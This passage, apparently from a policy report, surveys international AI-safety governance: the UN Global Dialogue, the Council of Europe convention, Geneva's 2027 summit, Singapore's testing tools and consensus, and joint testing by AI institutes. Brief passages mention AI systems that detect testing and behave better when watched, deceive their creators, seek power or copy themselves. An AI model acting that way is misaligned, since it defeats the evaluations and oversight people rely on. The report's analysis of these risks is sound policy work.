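| Second Dialogue, New York, May 2027 | Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea | The same, and consult governments on "common understandings" | Due before a UN review in September 2027 |

Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance in Geneva with Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new forum on cyber security. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States was absent. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a count of more than 3,000 participants, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog, gives more than 4,200.

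The chairs' main power was choosing the topics. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue and puts safe, secure and trustworthy AI first. The chairs grouped them into four themes and began with AI's opportunities, followed by gaps in access and capacity. Safety came third and human rights fourth.

This order was closer to what governments had asked for than to what others wanted. The chairs' consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The chairs may therefore have followed governments' priorities more than they shaped them. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting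 the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the chairs designed the themes carefully to keep every member state involved.

Tammsaar had hoped for more. Before the meeting, he said it should "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the UN's founding there in 1945. He also called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight".

The chairs published their summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

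- AI can help development, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Countries remain divided by differences in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so they need investment and cooperation.
- Developers and users of AI must consider human rights throughout its life cycle, and especially the protection of children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

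None of these areas includes a specific duty for the companies that build frontier models. The summary is the chairs' own account, and governments did not have to agree to it. The chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Dialogue therefore got AI governance discussed, which is the first of the five levels of uptake, but did not produce a norm that states could endorse.

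Different co-chairs might have put safety first, but they would have faced the same governments. Estonia gained visibility and contacts, as it had from its Security Council presidencies, but there is no public sign that any powerful state changed its position because Estonia was co-chair.

The 2027 chairs have a harder job because they must get governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review that September, which the Assembly may also use to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue in their present form. One of the chairs represents Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country with fewer than 50,000 people. A country that small has few diplomats to run months of consultations, so it will probably depend heavily on South Korea and the UN's staff.

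### The Council of Europe's convention

Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, chaired the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024. The convention is legally binding, at least on paper. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China.

In the main dispute, the United States and some others wanted the convention to cover only public authorities, while other governments and many campaigners wanted it to cover private developers in the same way. The final text requires each government to apply the convention's principles to its public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

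Switzerland belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, which may have helped Schneider mediate. The compromise kept the United States in the talks, and the United States signed the convention in September 2024. But the compromise also allows a government to join without placing any specific new duty on its AI companies.

Other exemptions matter for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's work on an unreleased model would therefore usually fall outside the convention.

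The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also has some value for safety, because members must require people to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium. It sets no special rules for the most capable models.

The convention was not yet in force in March 2026. It will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Switzerland, which chaired the negotiations, decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the next month. Its government planned to take until the end of 2026 to prepare the necessary changes to Swiss law for public consultation.

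The American signature is also weaker evidence of support than it was in 2024. CSIS counts the treaty among several Biden-era steps towards international AI governance, an approach the second Trump administration seems to have abandoned.

### Switzerland's summit

Switzerland will host the next in the series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. President Guy Parmelin announced this at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

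The meeting will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, about seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress for all, and promoting its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and recruit participants. A series of public events will precede the meeting.

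*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, a small sum for a government. The Swiss government will accept sponsorship but says sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. That promise will matter if AI companies help to pay, since some proposals at the summit could restrict them.

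Safety is only one of several Swiss aims. Switzerland Global Enterprise, the country's export and investment agency, writes in *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) that Switzerland wants to present itself as a dynamic centre of research and innovation, and that human rights will be one focus of the meeting. Speaking for about forty countries at the UN Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that AI should be "firmly anchored" in human rights (*fermement ancrée*; La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). He added that Switzerland wanted the 2027 summit to address participation by developing countries and to connect rules more closely with science and practical uses.

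Two days later Rösti said international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, because a government can want a few rules that protect human rights. But the second suggests Switzerland will not use the summit to press for strict duties on developers.

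A host can invite companies as well as governments, choose the sessions and prepare the first draft of any declaration. These powers are useful, but they don't guarantee agreement. When France hosted the 2025 summit, China signed the non-binding declaration but the United States did not. Swiss neutrality and Geneva's many international organisations may make it easier to bring both countries to the meeting, but whether they sign anything will depend mostly on Washington and Beijing.

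It is too early to judge what hosting will achieve. A declaration about prosperity and trust would be a diplomatic success for Switzerland but would add little to earlier texts. It would matter more if the United States, China and the main developers agreed on something outsiders could check, such as independent tests before a model's release.

### Singapore's tools and guidance

Singapore has concentrated on practical guidance. It produces documents and software that organisations can use without waiting for an international agreement, which makes its approach closer to the work of the naval lawyers at San Remo than to a treaty campaign.

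Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, which advises companies on subjects such as internal responsibilities and how far people should be involved in automated decisions. In 2022 it added AI Verify, a set of software tests and checklists that companies can use to examine, for instance, whether a system treats different groups fairly and whether small changes to the input make it fail. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that tried it before its launch.

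Singapore made AI Verify open source in 2023 and created a foundation to develop it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members. A second tool, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024. It runs standard tests on large language models and helps testers look for prompts that produce harmful answers.

Companies run AI Verify's tests themselves and decide whether to publish the results. AI Verify does not set a pass mark or certify that a system is safe. This makes the tools easy to adopt, but a company could also use them to look responsible without changing a product.

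In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that can plan a task and carry it out with software tools, such as a browser or a payment service. A chatbot that gives bad advice leaves the user to act on it, whereas an agent may act before anyone notices the mistake. The framework recommends four kinds of precaution:

- *Limit the risk in advance.* Organisations should choose suitable tasks and restrict the data and tools that an agent can reach.
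- *Keep people accountable.* They should decide who is responsible for the agent and require human approval at important points, especially before actions that are hard to reverse. They should also watch for reviewers who approve everything out of habit.
- *Use technical controls.* They should test agents before use, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
- *Prepare the users.* People should know what an agent is allowed to do and receive enough training to supervise it.

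These recommendations are specific enough for a bank or hospital to turn into staff instructions. However, they are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that deploy agents. They contain less guidance on what frontier developers should do while they train models or test them internally.

Singapore's 2019 framework provides the best evidence of adoption abroad. In February 2024, the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia endorsed a regional guide to AI governance and ethics at a meeting in Singapore. The guide uses the same four headings as Singapore's framework: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. This match is strong evidence that the guide drew on Singapore's wording.

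The adopted guide is also voluntary. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a draft to companies including Google, IBM and Meta for comment, and that the region was choosing a lighter approach than the EU had encouraged. Singapore therefore changed what its neighbours recommend to companies, but in a direction the companies had little reason to oppose.

In October 2023 Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk", which matches each part of AI Verify to the corresponding part of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company that follows one can see how much of the other it has already covered. The crosswalk saves companies work and gives Singapore's tool more credibility, but it did not require NIST to change its framework.

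Singapore has commercial aims as well as safety aims. Trusted rules help it attract AI companies, and common rules in the region let those companies sell to more customers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions Singapore's work on an ASEAN digital economy agreement, which aims for common rules on digital trade and secure cross-border data flows. These commercial aims can help safety, because a company may adopt better tests to reach a market. But they also give Singapore a reason to avoid rules that might drive developers away.

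### Coalitions of small states

Singapore has tried to share this experience with other small countries. In September 2024 it and Rwanda launched an *AI Playbook for Small States*. The playbook collects examples of how members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore chairs, have developed AI policies with little money or data and few specialists.

The playbook addresses a real problem, since a ministry with two or three people working on AI cannot study every foreign law itself. But its advice covers what small states can do at home, so it might have little effect on American and Chinese developers even if every member of the Forum followed it.

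Coalitions that seek influence abroad usually start by claiming a right to be heard. Chan Valverde argued that AI's development "affects all states and countries across the globe", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025). At the General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados concluded that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Governments that agree with this argument about fairness may still want very different rules.

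Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected speeches from that week and found that many governments wanted more access and a greater role in making the rules. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but said that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." None of these four states has a small population, but many smaller countries depend on foreign AI in the same way.

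Practical constraints help explain why access comes first. Chatham House points out that most of the advanced chips, computing power and AI capability are in the United States and China. Other countries often have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose weights they can download. A government that cannot run or examine an advanced model has trouble judging claims about its safety, so building capacity could eventually help with safety too. Even attending the talks can be difficult, and the resolution on the Dialogue asks donors to help pay for travel from developing countries.

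Finland and Norway, each with fewer than six million people, have organised a coalition with a clearer safety aim. On 21 September 2026 they launched a call for control of frontier AI models. It supports testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposes exploring an international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix, citing the Norwegian government, report that 22 leaders supported the call at its launch.

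This call asks more of developers than any area of convergence the UN chairs listed, but it is weakened by how few supporters it has, and perhaps by who they are. If each of the 22 leaders represents one UN member, together they represent about 11% of the membership, far below the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. An endorsement from the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, would matter more than another twenty from countries with no frontier developers.

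### Is it only talk?

Critics doubt that forums like the Global Dialogue can lead to action. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) welcomed the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as a shift away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa. But Aneja and Gupta concluded that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue". The UN cannot turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms that delegates discussed.

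Aneja and Gupta also criticise the focus on access. They argue that it assumes more AI is good for development and distracts from who benefits. In their view, delegates paid too little attention to the responsibility of frontier companies and of governments that promote or misuse AI. This criticism differs from Nigeria's. A forum that put safety first would please one group of critics but annoy many of the governments whose participation makes the forum universal.

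The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that because the Dialogue is open to all countries on formally equal terms, it has a legitimacy that the G7 and the summits lack. It accepts that including everyone also makes substantial agreement harder. An EJIL: Talk! article found, for example, that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly supported human rights law in their Geneva statements, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in theirs. The article considers access to technology the one recurring theme that could produce commitments.

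Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, but thinks it can help other countries connect their rules. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that these countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories and similar documents. They would also make their incident reporting systems compatible and develop ways to evaluate models in several languages.

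Much of the criticism still holds under this defence, which does not depend on directly changing what the two leading AI powers do. But it offers a way to influence companies. A developer that sells in fifty countries would save money if they all accepted the same test results, and regulators could learn from one another's incident reports. Private security companies accepted outside monitoring for a similar financial reason, since the US State Department required it for contracts.

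The comparison also shows that Costa Rica's proposal lacks a requirement for developers to fill in the common reporting form. Such a form has little effect unless a government makes it mandatory, and few governments outside the EU have imposed binding duties of this kind. Small states could add the requirement to their own contracts for AI systems, ideally together, because a large developer could do without any one of their markets.

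## Have expert hubs set norms for AI safety?

Experts were proposing norms for AI well before most governments took an interest. In January 2017 a group of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose founders include the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. One principle was that developers should cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another. Another was that AI systems that can improve themselves should be subject to strict controls.

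More than 3,800 researchers and experts had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by August 2018, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, according to Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) supported the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy, but such a resolution imposes no duties. A second endorsement, the California State Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), passed the Assembly 74 to 0, and its last recorded step is referral to a Senate committee. Hassabis and Musk now lead rival developers, and the principles never specified what cooperation would require of them.

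The Montréal Declaration of December 2018 came out of a broader consultation. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how the Université de Montréal and a Quebec research fund spent more than a year consulting citizens, experts, officials and companies. The declaration's ten principles include privacy, equity, democratic participation and caution. According to Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, the drafters wanted them to form the basis of new rules and laws. They presented the text to a Canadian parliamentary committee, and Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 306 signatories. But the general AI law that Canada's government proposed in 2022 lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. As with Asilomar, an organisation could sign without changing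 any product, and outsiders could not tell whether it was following the principles.

The expert bodies now working on AI safety mostly summarise evidence, list the research that needs doing, or develop tests, rather than set out general principles.

| Body | Who runs it | Who takes part | Latest output | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government commissioned it and hosts its secretariat | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Second edition, February 2026 | No policies |
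| UN scientific panel | The UN | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Preliminary report, July 2026 | No policies |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government, with two non-governmental groups | More than 100 people from 13 countries, including company staff | Second edition, July 2026 | Research priorities, and practices for managing AI agents |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A non-profit | Senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Whatever the scientists agree on |
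| Network of government AI institutes | Its members, with the UK as coordinator | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing, July 2026 | Test methods |

### Two summaries of the evidence

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine nations and three international organisations each nominated an adviser, while the independent experts kept full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The Tallinn Manual's Hague Process divided the work in a similar way. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also signed the Asilomar principles, leads the experts. The Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well developers manage them. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry,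 Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

*TIME* reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the Report, although it had supported the first. The Report's conclusions therefore no longer have the endorsement of the government with the most influence over frontier AI developers.

The best evidence of the Report's influence on official rules is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The Report's first edition had examined that risk six months earlier. Bengio also chaired the code's working group on technical risk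 mitigation, and Daniel Privitera, the first edition's lead writer, was one of the group's vice-chairs.

The people who summarised the evidence also helped write the rules, which fits the theory that experts have more influence when they or their allies hold official posts. But the AI Act had already mentioned problems of control in 2024, so the code would probably have covered the risk anyway. The Report may have affected how seriously the drafters took that risk.

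The International AI Safety Report had a less direct influence in California. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the governor cited the Report for some of the evidence in its own study of frontier AI, and added policy proposals. State legislators drew on that study for a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Changes in company policy are harder to credit to the Report. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The Report recorded this trend, but new laws and earlier promises to governments could also explain it. The update adds that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice is still uncertain.

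The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does a similar job for a wider audience. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists experts from Singapore and from Saint Kitts and Nevis among its 40 members. The panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree.

Its first report went to the Global Dialogue in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the report's findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations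 because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

One idea clearly passed from one body to the other. The 2025 International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, but those that wait for clear evidence may act too late. The UN panel makes much the same argument. Since Bengio leads both bodies, the repetition shows that the idea reached a new audience, but it doesn't show that other experts arrived at it independently.

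Governments' responses to the panel have been mixed. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In Geneva, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty, although some accounts described the United States as absent. Some participants in a later expert meeting thought the panel had helped the UN's discussions move beyond capacity-building to safety and security. If they are right, the panel has influenced discussion, the first of the five levels of uptake.

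At the report's launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, drew the policy conclusion that the scientists had avoided, telling governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). A panel that makes no recommendations needs someone like Guterres to make them, and that person chooses which findings to emphasise.

### Singapore's research agenda

In April 2025, Singapore brought together over 100 experts from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). It published the first Singapore Consensus that May. The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed another meeting in May 2026.

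The first draft starts from proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar reviews. The steering committee and all participants comment on it in writing and in discussion, and it goes through several revisions. A Singaporean government agency shares the secretariat with Concordia AI, a group based in Beijing, and the Future of Life Institute. Contributors speak for themselves, but their employers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, as did researchers from a Chinese state institute, but the list includes nobody from the US government.

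Few other AI texts have brought American and Chinese developers together in this way. The Consensus achieves this partly by concentrating on areas of mutual interest, where a company can share knowledge without helping a rival much. It compares these with aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus exchange information. The priorities fall into four areas:

- *Risk assessment*, such as tests that still work when a model recognises that someone is testing it.
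- *Development*, including ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download.
- *Control*, meaning methods of monitoring a system after its release and stopping it if necessary.
- *Societal resilience*, which the second edition added because prevention alone had not stopped a rise in misuse and accidents.

The Consensus comes close to policy in places, although it describes itself as "not a policy document". It calls for agreed risk thresholds, shared incident reporting and secure access for independent testers. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

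It is hard to tell whether these ideas have shaped anyone's rules, because many of them came from existing rules. The Consensus cites the EU's AI Act and the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of requirements to assess risk. The companion report also draws on industry practice and on government frameworks in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. So when a company follows one of these practices, it may just be doing what it did before. A regulator or developer adopting the ten agent principles as a set would be better evidence of influence, but the principles have been public for only about five months.

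The Consensus could also change what funders pay for, an effect that would be easier to check. If a government programme copied its priorities, or American and Chinese laboratories began a joint project on one of them, Singapore could claim some influence. But better research wouldn't guarantee safer products. The Consensus acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

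### The scientists' dialogues

Scientists can make bolder proposals when governments and companies don't have to agree to them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent researchers such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who is on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

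In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power or deceiving its creators. The Venice statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, added a way to enforce them. Frontier developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the lines, and governments could deny market access to those that failed to meet global standards. The statement also called for incident reporting.

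In July 2025 the developer Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Many other people were already using the phrase "red lines" by then. The general idea did not start at the Beijing meeting, since Anthropic had adopted a policy based on dangerous capabilities before it, in September 2023.

An agreement between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026 may also reflect expert influence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries will create a channel for handling AI incidents and planned official talks for November. The Venice scientists had asked for something similar, but accounts of the summit do not credit them. The summit also produced an agreement on military crisis communications, which could just as easily have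 been the model.

Other unofficial talks, often called Track 2 dialogues, deal more directly with security. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI since 2019, and it has discussed the danger of combining AI with nuclear command systems. Such talks may have prepared officials for the 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden on human control of nuclear weapons, but the meetings are confidential, so participants can rarely prove what they contributed.

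The bodies also share many people. Bengio takes part in almost all of them. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, was scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) describes Scott Singer as also a convener of Track 2 dialogues. This overlap makes the group look like an epistemic community and helps ideas spread quickly. It also means that five texts making the same point may rest on the judgement of a fairly small number of people.

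### Testing models together

The network of government AI institutes works on practical questions about testing. Ten members, each with an institute or office, founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. The new name probably also helped keep the US involved, since the American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name.

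The network has run three joint tests:

| Date | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One downloadable model, including its performance in several languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | How well two downloadable models followed safety rules in ten languages | Singapore, Japan and the UK |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud and cyberattacks | UK, Singapore and Japan |

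In the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages such as Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and compared human judgements of the answers with an AI model's. They found that safeguards varied by language and that the AI model judged answers less reliably in some languages than in others. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss such failures. The subject also suited Singapore, which has four official languages and many multilingual neighbours.

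The agent exercise was mainly about how to run such tests. An agent can take many paths through a task, so its final answer may not show a dangerous step it took. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The published lists of participants for the language and agent exercises do not include the United States.

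In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how independent evaluators should define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities, and record the settings so that others can compare results. Singapore's institute wrote an accompanying article on testing whole AI products instead of only the underlying models. Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money is short.

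A large state, the United States, had the clearest influence on this guidance, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to benchmark testing. In February 2026, NIST (2026) wrote that the network's early consensus reflected many of its own institute's efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The United States had a smaller role in some joint tests, but it supplied much of the basic method in the written guidance, to which small members could add topics such as language and whole-product testing.

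### Can test methods become norms through use?

The three kinds of expert product have different users, and so different ways of affecting what developers do.

| Product | Who can use it | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of evidence | Legislators, officials and negotiators | Which risks they think need rules | Somebody else has to decide on the rules |
| List of research priorities | Funders and laboratories | What scientists study | Nobody has to fund or apply the research |
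| Test method | Government institutes, auditors and developers | How people measure a risk | It does not settle how much risk is acceptable |

Summaries have so far influenced law most visibly, because people drafting laws need evidence that a risk deserves attention. Test methods have the most immediate users, as the San Remo Manual did.

A testing method can spread because testers want to compare their results. If one institute reports that a model failed 5% of its tests and another reports 20%, the difference may come from the model's settings or the scoring rules. Using the same software and settings removes some of that doubt. Independent evaluators then have a reason to adopt them too, and a regulator or large customer may eventually ask for results in the same form. In *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) says it wants a test in Nairobi to carry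 the same weight in New York.

The early part of this process is already happening. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. The number of potential users is also growing. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute that will work with foreign partners towards common standards.

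The EU could give the network's voluntary guidance legal force without a treaty, as sometimes happens with technical standards. Its AI Office belongs to the network and, under the AI Act, can evaluate the most capable models itself. If the Office used the network's methods to check whether companies were complying with the law, developers would have a strong reason to use them too.

But a shared test method is a norm about measurement. Two governments could use the same software, find that a model can help attack a power grid, and still disagree about whether the company may release it. The network's guidance does not set a pass mark. The Singapore Consensus calls for agreed thresholds, which would be closer to a norm of safe conduct. Companies and governments would find thresholds much harder to accept, because a threshold could block a valuable product.

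Common tests can also become outdated or misleading. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave better than in ordinary use. Developers can also improve a model's score on a familiar benchmark without making the model safer. If every institute used the same method, its flaws would affect all their results. The network therefore needs to keep revising its guidance, and some institutes should keep trying different methods.

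### Disagreement, dependence and access

Critics have reason to doubt that these bodies can speak with authority, because experts still disagree about the most serious risks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. People who think loss of control is unlikely may also be less willing to attend a two-day meeting about it in Singapore, so participants may agree with one another more than researchers generally do.

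One reply is that experts can agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make society more resilient, a subject the Singapore Consensus added in 2026. The UN panel can also record disagreements, much as the Tallinn Manual's commentary did. This approach works for research and measurement, but it helps less with a burdensome rule, such as delaying a model's release, because the case for such a rule depends heavily on how likely and how bad the harm would be.

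The bodies also depend on the companies they assess. Company staff helped write the Singapore Consensus, and its steering committee includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Government institutes have tested some models before release, but the companies decided whether to let them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose. In July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the UN panel's preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence.

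Excluding companies would also be a problem, because they know the most about unreleased models and would have to carry out many of the recommendations. Norwegian shipowners helped pay for one of the San Remo meetings, and navies still trusted the result. Involving companies is riskier when they can withdraw something the experts need. An institute that fears losing access to models has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no company asks it to. A legal right to test them would reduce that pressure, but Britain's institute has no such right.

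Access also depends on where developers are based. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Washington reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain is a close American ally with one of the world's best-funded institutes, so a hub in Tallinn or Singapore would have even less influence over such a decision.

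Small hubs can still do useful work without early access. Anyone can download open-weight models, which the Singapore Consensus estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also brought together participants from 14 countries to look for leaks in AI applications in English and regional languages. Such tests can expose problems that large institutes overlook. But a developer cannot use them to decide whether to release a closed model next week, and if that model has a new ability to carry out cyberattacks, a warning three months later may be too late.

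## Could a process like Tallinn's work for AI safety?

Lawyers can write a manual without access to unreleased models, so a small hub could produce one even if no developer cooperated. One such project, the West Point Manual on AI in warfare, is already under way. Michael Schmitt, who directed both Tallinn groups, leads it with Sean Watts at the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. According to the institute's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, drafting began in January 2025 and should continue into 2027.

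The directors have divided the work among partners in several countries. The US Naval War College held a drafting workshop on maritime law, the Netherlands Defence Academy helped with the work on cyber operations that use AI, and another partner met AI companies in May 2025. According to NUS CIL's account of the Singapore workshop, the project began with lethal autonomous weapons but now also covers software that helps commanders make decisions. A "red team" will look for weaknesses in the draft, and the directors plan to consult governments. Estonia has had only a minor part. The managing director, Klaudia Klonowska, presented the project at the Tallinn centre's annual conference in May 2026.

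The manual may help a military lawyer decide whether an officer can rely on an AI system's choice of targets, but it won't help anyone decide whether a company should release a new model. No equivalent manual on civilian frontier AI seems to be under way. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, ask the UN to appoint a special rapporteur to clarify how existing frameworks apply to AI agents. They also describe a Global Call in which more than 300 experts and 90 organisations urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Setting those red lines would require a new agreement rather than a restatement of existing law, and governments had not reached one by early December.

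### Four differences between cyber operations and frontier AI

| | Cyber operations | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Treaties and custom on force, intervention and armed conflict | Little that tells a developer how to test or release a model |
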